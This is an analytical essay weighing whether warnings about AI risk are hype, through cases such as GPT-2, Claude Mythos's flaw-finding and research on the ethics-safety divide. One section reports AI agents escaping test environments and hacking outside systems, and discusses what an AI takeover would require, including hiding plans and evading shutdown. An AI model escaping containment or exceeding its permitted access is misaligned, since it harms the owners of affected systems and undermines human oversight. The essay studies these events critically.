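On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could often continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model and published only a much smaller version.

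OpenAI called this decision "an experiment", admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and said some researchers could already reproduce the model. The press was less careful, and the digital rights group EFF complained about headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" and about "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

OpenAI was partly to blame for the headlines. According to The Next Web, it had briefed journalists in advance, while the language researcher Matt Gardner knew of no researchers who had seen the large model. OpenAI's staff later explained that they had never known GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't completely sure it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general.

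François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, called the decision a fearmongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources but hardly slow down malicious people, who could rebuild the model from published ideas.

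Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the danger more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford. He did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, but was sure that people would use it maliciously.

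OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse before each step. It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the full size in August. By then, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had already recreated the model, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI released the full model in November, when it still saw "no strong evidence of misuse".

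Outside partners found that some of the feared misuses were possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

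The GPT-2 case supports the critics. During the nine months of staged release, nobody found the harms that OpenAI had listed, and within six months a recent graduate had made the secrecy largely pointless. OpenAI admitted it could have missed some misuse, but the full model has now been public for seven years without any known disaster.

OpenAI and Howard were more accurate about the technology than about GPT-2. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 articles under the names of seven journalists the Iranian operators had invented. Howard had predicted this kind of misuse, but it involved much better models than GPT-2. Even then, the Iranians' AI-written comments on social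 media seem to have attracted little attention.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

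Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which the participants would pay.

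InfoQ (2026) reported that commenters on Reddit soon brought up GPT-2. Sam Altman, whose own company had held back GPT-2, called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison disagreed, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

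The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave more detailed reasons for doubt in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the testers had switched off a layer of protection that attackers would face in real life, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified tests, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus felt that "we were played", but he also thought the demonstration proved that regulation and technical defences needed work. Some of the exaggeration he complained about came from a newspaper columnist who had worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

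Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, also saw "solid incremental progress". Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from about 33 percent to 17, so this benchmark alone can't show whether the improvement was large.

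### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

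The institute shared one of Marcus's reservations. Its simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version overcame that failure in May, completing the second simulation in three of ten attempts and the first in six. The institute had underestimated how fast models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that their hacking abilities doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos and OpenAI's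 GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate. GPT-5.5's result supports Marcus's view that Mythos did not stand far above every other model, and it bears out Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including 271 that it found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and repaired in a single release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Some of the flaws Mozilla found with AI had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

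Mozilla's account also gives reasons for calm. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Firefox's existing defences stopped many of the models' attempts. The company had also found serious flaws using Opus 4.6, and it partly credited the software it had built around the models. The models found flaws faster and in greater numbers than human researchers, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no flaw that "an elite human researcher" could not have found.

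A Mythos scan of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl team examined them and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype was "primarily marketing".

But curl was an unusually hard target. Programmers had tested it heavily for years, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg stressed that AI tools in general find flaws far better than traditional ones. In June the project fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that six of the 18 were found by AISLE, a company whose AI tools Stenberg's team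 had used before. In early October Stenberg (2026) announced another 22, including the first with a high severity rating since 2023.

The later discoveries suggest that Anthropic's model missed a good deal in curl. But they make it hard to argue that there was little left to find in curl, or that AI-assisted hacking was just Anthropic publicity.

Anthropic soon released a related model, Fable, to the public. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with more safeguards and filters. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls, citing the fear that hostile users could get around these protections. The controls lasted only about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A critic could fairly ask how a technology that was too dangerous for the public in April was safe enough by June. Anthropic would answer that it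 had planned from the start to add safeguards and release such models more widely. The delay also gave organisations like Mozilla time to repair their software.

Mythos is a much weaker example of hype than GPT-2. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a guess about how people might use fluent text, and the harm it described did not appear. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos may have been good marketing, but outsiders confirmed the ability it had warned about and repaired real flaws that the model had found. Critics were right that Mythos was less exceptional than the coverage implied, and that nobody had shown it could defeat strong defences.

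### Biology and escaped agents

Safety researchers have long feared that AI will help people without scientific training make biological weapons. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can explain a procedure, but laboratory work also takes practice and manual skill. The result counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast.

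But a trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that already exist. This was Anthropic's own judgement, and it does not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. A new trial with current models would be much better evidence.

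Warnings about losing control of AI systems have held up better. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers doubt that it can, because EU law exempts some research.

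AI agents have now broken out of tests and into other people's computers, so this is no longer one of the "imaginary scenarios" that Bender and Hanna dismissed in 2024. Such incidents are also hard to dismiss as advertising, because the owners of the hacked systems could contradict a false account.

The incidents were still far from an AI takeover. An agent might leave its test environment only because doing so helps with its task, without any lasting aim of its own. The disclosures show that two leading companies could not reliably contain their agents, but not that the agents would hide their plans for months or defeat a determined attempt to shut them down, which most extinction scenarios require.

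Lazar, Howard and Narayanan predicted in May 2023 that people using AI maliciously would be a danger much sooner than a rogue AI would. They were right about the order. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its model for espionage, and the widely reported cases of agents breaking into outside systems came the following summer. But the two were less than a year apart, so governments had little time to deal with the first problem before the second arrived.

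### Dismissals of what AI can do

Skeptics' claim that language models only imitate text has held up poorly. Bender and Hanna compared chatbots to a Magic 8 Ball, implying that a chatbot's answers have meaning only because readers supply it. But in 2026 AI models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and on 4 December OpenAI published its model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

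OpenAI had released another AI proof in October, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This seriously weakens the Magic 8 Ball comparison, because a generous reader might see sense in a vague paragraph, while a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows. The skeptics could still be right that language models have no experiences or do not understand words as people do, but they can no longer use that to argue that the models cannot do difficult intellectual work.

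Others thought progress was running out, but the field did not stall. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Marcus did have some reason for his view. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and some of the best mathematical work of 2026 pairs language models with a proof checker.

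Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments and leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

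LeCun's house cat comparison of October 2024 is harder to judge because it was mainly about understanding the physical world, which a proof in topology does not demonstrate. But the comparison also suggested that the models were too limited to be dangerous, and Mythos did not need that kind of understanding to find flaws in Firefox.

### Benchmarks and real work

High benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do real work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task (Epoch AI, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

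In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

This is one organisation's work, graded by its own staff, and other employers might set a lower standard. Still, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's long-standing distrust of benchmarks. A week before Epoch published its results, they and Bommasani described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A proof is either valid or not, but no program can check whether a research report emphasises the right finding.

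The same difference matters for forecasts of danger. Breaking into a computer is more like proving a theorem than writing a good report, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. A model could therefore be a dangerous hacker but a mediocre analyst. Taking over the world would require long planning under uncertainty as well as hacking, and models still seem weaker at such planning.

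### From capability to extinction

One success is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something. A forecast of extinction is harder to confirm, because AI would have to become powerful enough to overcome human resistance, pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and escape every attempt to contain or correct it.

Someone might, for example, give the first condition a 50 percent chance, the second a 20 percent chance if the first holds, and the third a 30 percent chance if the first two hold. Their estimate of the chance of extinction would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3 percent. If new results convinced them that AI will certainly become powerful enough, and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to 6 percent. That is a good reason to worry more, but it is still well below Hubinger's 10 percent.

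In practice the other numbers may change too. A more capable system might be better at hiding its aims or escaping control, which would raise the third number. But capable models also help defenders. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the flaws in software "finite" and said that defenders could finally find them all. Proofs in mathematics do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

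The rapid progress of AI in 2026 weakens the claim that warnings about it are exaggerated, but doesn't confirm the most extreme warnings. It removes the simplest reason for dismissing them, which is that the technology doesn't work. Researchers still disagree about how AI systems will behave and whether people can control them, and several of the best-known forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived.

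| Forecast | Date made | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: in six to 12 months, AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 |
| Hinton: AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | May 2023 | 2028 to 2043 |
| Hubinger: a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 | September 2036 |
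| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts: an even chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 | 2047 |

Hubinger's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2036, because an estimate slightly above 10 percent means he expects humanity to survive. Amodei's forecast has an earlier deadline, September 2027, but he said what models "could be capable of", so the absence of an attack on the internet by then would not prove him wrong.

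A test of capability would be fairer, and the AI Security Institute plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Amodei's warning will look exaggerated if the best models of mid-2027 cannot get through networks that people are defending, but if they can, skeptics will have to explain why other networks on the internet would be safer.

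## How separate the two communities are, and attempts to join them

Better tests of AI would help to settle whether the warnings are exaggerated, but a test that only one community trusts is unlikely to persuade the other. Whether ethics and safety researchers could design tests together depends partly on why they are divided. Withdrawing the accusation of hype might help if it caused the division, but would change little if they were already divided for other reasons.

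The division is older than the public quarrel over hype, since researchers were already proposing to bridge it in 2019. Bristow and colleagues think it stems partly from a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics scholars tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Their moral priorities also differ. Safety researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics scholars give priority to the people who are already worst off.

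Bristow and colleagues point out that the disagreement about runaway AI also affects whether people believe in one another's good faith. Someone who finds an AI takeover absurd will struggle to believe that a well-paid engineer fears one, and may conclude that the engineer has a financial motive for saying so. On this account, the claim about motives grows out of the claim about exaggeration. It can still make the division worse, because few people want to write a paper with someone who has accused them of dishonesty.

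Some of the separation comes from where researchers publish, not from the dispute over hype. According to Transformer, safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, several reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write that kind of paper, or they were too busy. Avoiding these venues cuts them off from most academics, including ethics scholars.

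### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept the 6,442 that were about AI ethics or AI safety, and built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community.

To illustrate the measure, suppose a network has 100 co-author links, of which 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. Then 83 links stay within a community. Of the 64 links that involve a safety researcher, 47, or 73 percent, join two safety researchers. For ethics researchers the figure is 36 out of 53, or 68 percent. Roytburg and Miller report almost exactly these percentages for the two communities. If the people in the example chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the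 links would stay within a community, so the separation is real.

The example leaves out people who work in both fields, and the published figures are consistent only if the calculation also has no group for them. But Roytburg and Miller count 51 percent of authors with two or more papers as having mixed profiles. They must have either excluded these authors from the 83.1 percent figure or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the communities look more separate than they are.

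The count of mixed authors is unreliable too, because it depends on 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list includes ordinary research words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed just because its authors tested a program. In a trial with hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false positive rates of 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, and it agreed with human judges more than 90 percent of the time. But they still used keywords to sort the remaining papers between ethics and safety.

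Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. This is compatible with the 51 percent figure, because an author who writes one safety paper and one ethics paper has a mixed profile without combining the two subjects in either paper.

The abstract also states that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities. The detailed results are about authors instead. If an ethics scholar and a safety researcher have never written a paper together but have each written one with Ana, the shortest route between them runs through Ana. Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the communities ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors, and concluded that the connection was fragile.

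This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random across the same network. A few prolific co-authors connect most people in this network, whatever their field.

Their measure of distance has a similar complication. A route of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent that random labels would produce. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to have a short route to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

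Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. This is plausible, but co-authorship alone cannot establish it. Taking the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, would show whether 83.1 percent is unusual. Roytburg and Miller also pooled the papers from 2020 to 2025, so their figures cannot show whether joint work became rarer after accusations of hype spread in 2023.

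### Shared problems

In March 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two communities study, using 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Most of the 1,780 safety papers came from laboratories, research groups and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed. To find overlaps, the same researcher also checked which ethics papers fitted the safety categories and which safety papers fitted the ethics categories.

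They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- badly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- conditions that differ from those in training
- malicious use

The two fields often approach the same problem differently. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, a safety researcher would typically measure how much its accuracy falls, and an ethics researcher would check whether it falls further for some groups of patients. Both would want to know how the model reaches its answers, but ethics papers mostly treat explanations as a way to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety papers treat them as a way to prevent one.

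The two communities' methods overlap less. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, but safety researchers almost never do. Ethics researchers, in turn, had not taken up the safety researchers' practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Silva and Oduro's finding that papers on racial harm rarely use the language of safety fits this pattern.

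Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' texts were each year and found that the fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Their data run to July 2025, so the quarrel over hype does not seem to have driven the fields' subjects apart. But they warn that some of the recent similarity may come from researchers writing with AI, which makes everyone's prose more alike. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers in the two fields work on many of the same problems, but usually with different collaborators.

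### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers deal with the tensions between the fields. The last column shows how each one applies to the hype charge.

| Mode | What people do | How they might treat the hype charge |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other community | Call the warnings advertising, or say that the critics only want status |
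| Disengagement | Avoid discussing the disagreement | Ignore the charge and return to technical work |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences and committees but keep separate agendas | Mention both present and future harms, then discuss only one |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work on shared problems | Agree on a test of whether the warnings are exaggerated |

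The motive claim is usually a form of radical confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation gone wrong include attributing malign intent to leading figures in AI safety and dismissing ethics research as too minor to matter for humanity's long-term future. The exaggeration claim can be a form of critical bridging if the person making it explains what evidence would prove it wrong. Richards and colleagues came close to this when they listed the checkpoints an AI would have to pass before it could wipe out humanity.

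Confrontation can also be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that it can expose what Gieryn called boundary work, by which communities "police legitimacy". It can reveal who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues bring status, and which problems funders consider worth money. Bender and Hanna exposed some of this when they objected that officials were treating company reports as science. Their language was hostile, but a polite conference panel might never have asked why a regulator should give a company's unreviewed report more weight than a refereed paper.

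Disengagement avoids open conflict, but when safety researchers never answer ethics scholars' criticism, newcomers learn about those scholars from other people's insults. The same happens in reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, but they concede that funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which they did not study, may be the main causes of radical confrontation, in which case listing shared problems will not end it.

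### Two views of AI, or many

Some of the disagreement is about what AI is, and it does not match the division between the two fields. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool" tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

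These views could explain much of the accusation that AI risk warnings are hype. To someone who thinks of AI as a tool, a warning about what it might want sounds like exaggeration meant to sell it. But none of the survey's nine statements was about the motives of people who give these warnings, so the survey does not show who accuses them of hype.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people hold views common to both. About 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the two figures add up to 120 percent, at least roughly a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

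Field thinks the experts' limited knowledge of safety research explains some of their skepticism. Only 21 percent of them knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

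But the causation could also run the other way, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about these ideas. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology, and opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of years of study, but the result gives little support to the hope that hearing the argument would be enough to persuade skeptics.

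The survey had no category for ethics scholars, and only 9.3 percent of participants were safety researchers, so it would be wrong to equate its clusters with the two communities. For example, an engineer can think of AI as a tool without having any interest in discrimination. One participant said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and many ethics scholars would agree.

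Bristow and colleagues go further and argue that there are many distinct positions on AI. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and much else. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, too many for two labels to describe. Open-source developers, security professionals and people outside rich countries often fit neither label.

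They worry that the labels could become self-fulfilling. Once opinions line up into two camps, people find it easier to stereotype their opponents, and fewer act as "surprising validators", people who unexpectedly support the other side on some point. Narayanan was one when he admitted he had been wrong about distraction.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, began chairing a steering committee in May 2024 to create a joint organisation, which became the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) that November. IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with it. Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, sits on one of IASEAI's committees.

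Mitchell and Geoffrey Hinton both took part in the first IASEAI conference, in Paris in February 2025, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. Less than two years earlier, Mitchell had publicly accused Hinton of skipping over present harms. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. At the second conference, in February 2026, researchers from the German institute DFKI helped organise a workshop on collaboration between disciplines.

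Getting the two communities to attend the same events has been easier than getting them to work together. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference. Interviewees valued the event but felt it still reflected safety more than ethics. One said "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the bridging "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller observed that the association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, which is typical of compartmentalized coexistence.

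The survey itself is more encouraging. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one area of research. People from different disciplines also gave similar ratings for the seriousness of four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. But researchers who attend a joint conference are probably more open to the other field than those who stay away.

### Research on sociotechnical safety

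Some researchers want to join the fields through a shared subject, sociotechnical safety, which examines an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. A safety researcher could score the chatbot's replies to a fixed set of prompts, but dependence develops over weeks, so somebody also has to study the users. Ethics researchers have more experience with that kind of study.

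In *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers from every discipline said they would value more studies of people than they now do. One obstacle is cost. One interviewee had planned an experiment that would have cost about $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Status is also an obstacle, and one theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as women's work. Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines.

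Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because they found it unclear what the term covers and how it differs from existing safety research. But a loose term can help at first. In Tech Policy Press, Victor Zhenyi Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a concept that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights and biosecurity under the same heading.

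The disagreement also appears in AI policy. Wang compares California's SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage, with a 2022 White House blueprint that counted discrimination as a safety problem. A model could meet one document's definition of safety and fail the other's.

### A joint statement by rival forecasters

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, by their account, were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

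The statement lists eleven points of agreement. It says that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control critical infrastructure or weapons. It also says that companies should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors in, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous whichever side is right about where it would lead.

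The *AI 2027* team still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the long run. The team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a lack of real-world experience would slow such systems down. They expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

The two sides can agree and still be wrong. Both thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture already makes that forecast look too cautious. Their benchmark forecast, that AI might match human experts on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, was closer, as GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score slightly earlier.

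The statement is a good example of critical bridging, because its authors set out their disagreements and began designing measurements to show which future is arriving. None of its eleven points is about who profits from warnings, which probably made the statement easier to write. It joined people who expect fast progress with people who expect slow progress, but it did little to bring ethics scholars and safety researchers together, because its points don't include discrimination, surveillance or exploited labour.

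### Whether bridging absorbs ethics into safety

Some ethics scholars do not want closer ties between the two fields. Bristow and colleagues cite a July 2023 essay by Emily Bender whose title calls talk of a "schism" between them "ahistorical". "Schism" implies that one community split in two, but the fields have largely separate origins.

A more practical objection is that the richer community will set the terms of any union. For example, a joint fund for research on harm from AI might have eight reviewers from safety and two from ethics. Even without ill will, the reviewers could fund years of work on runaway agents and never support a study of wage theft by management software. Ethics scholars would then have lent their reputation to the fund and received little in return.

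IASEAI's funding gives this worry some substance. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is a large donor. It recommended $1.85 million in general support in a grant notice titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and another $1.95 million in a second notice with the same title (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The notices are not evidence that the institute influences the programme, and people known for their work on present harms hold posts in the association. But an ethics scholar who considers the institute's warnings hype has an understandable reason to hesitate before joining.

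*Studying People to Study AI* warns that unification from above could lead to gatekeeping and to "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a study only to make it look valid. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that bridging the two communities also has risks, and that confrontation may be more useful than their approach allows for when a compromise would weaken the rules for AI companies.

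The finding that safety papers have moved towards ethics papers may mean that ethics scholars are influencing safety research, or that safety researchers are taking over their subjects. One way to tell would be to check whether the newer safety papers cite ethics research and involve the people an AI system affects. Safety research almost never involves those people, which suggests that it has adopted the subjects of ethics research more than its methods.

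The design of joint work can limit the danger. Roytburg and Miller recommend review panels drawn from both fields, and benchmarks that require a model to resist manipulation and treat groups fairly at the same time. Requiring a model to pass both parts matters because if a benchmark averaged the two scores, a model with 95 for resisting manipulation and 55 for fairness would get 75, and its developer could raise that score without making the model fairer.

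Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics scholars would cooperate if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could accept this promotion claim without giving up any belief about the danger, but the evidence for it is too thin to establish it. The two sides could instead test the claim together, agreeing on the design of an experiment and on what each result would mean before either sees the data.
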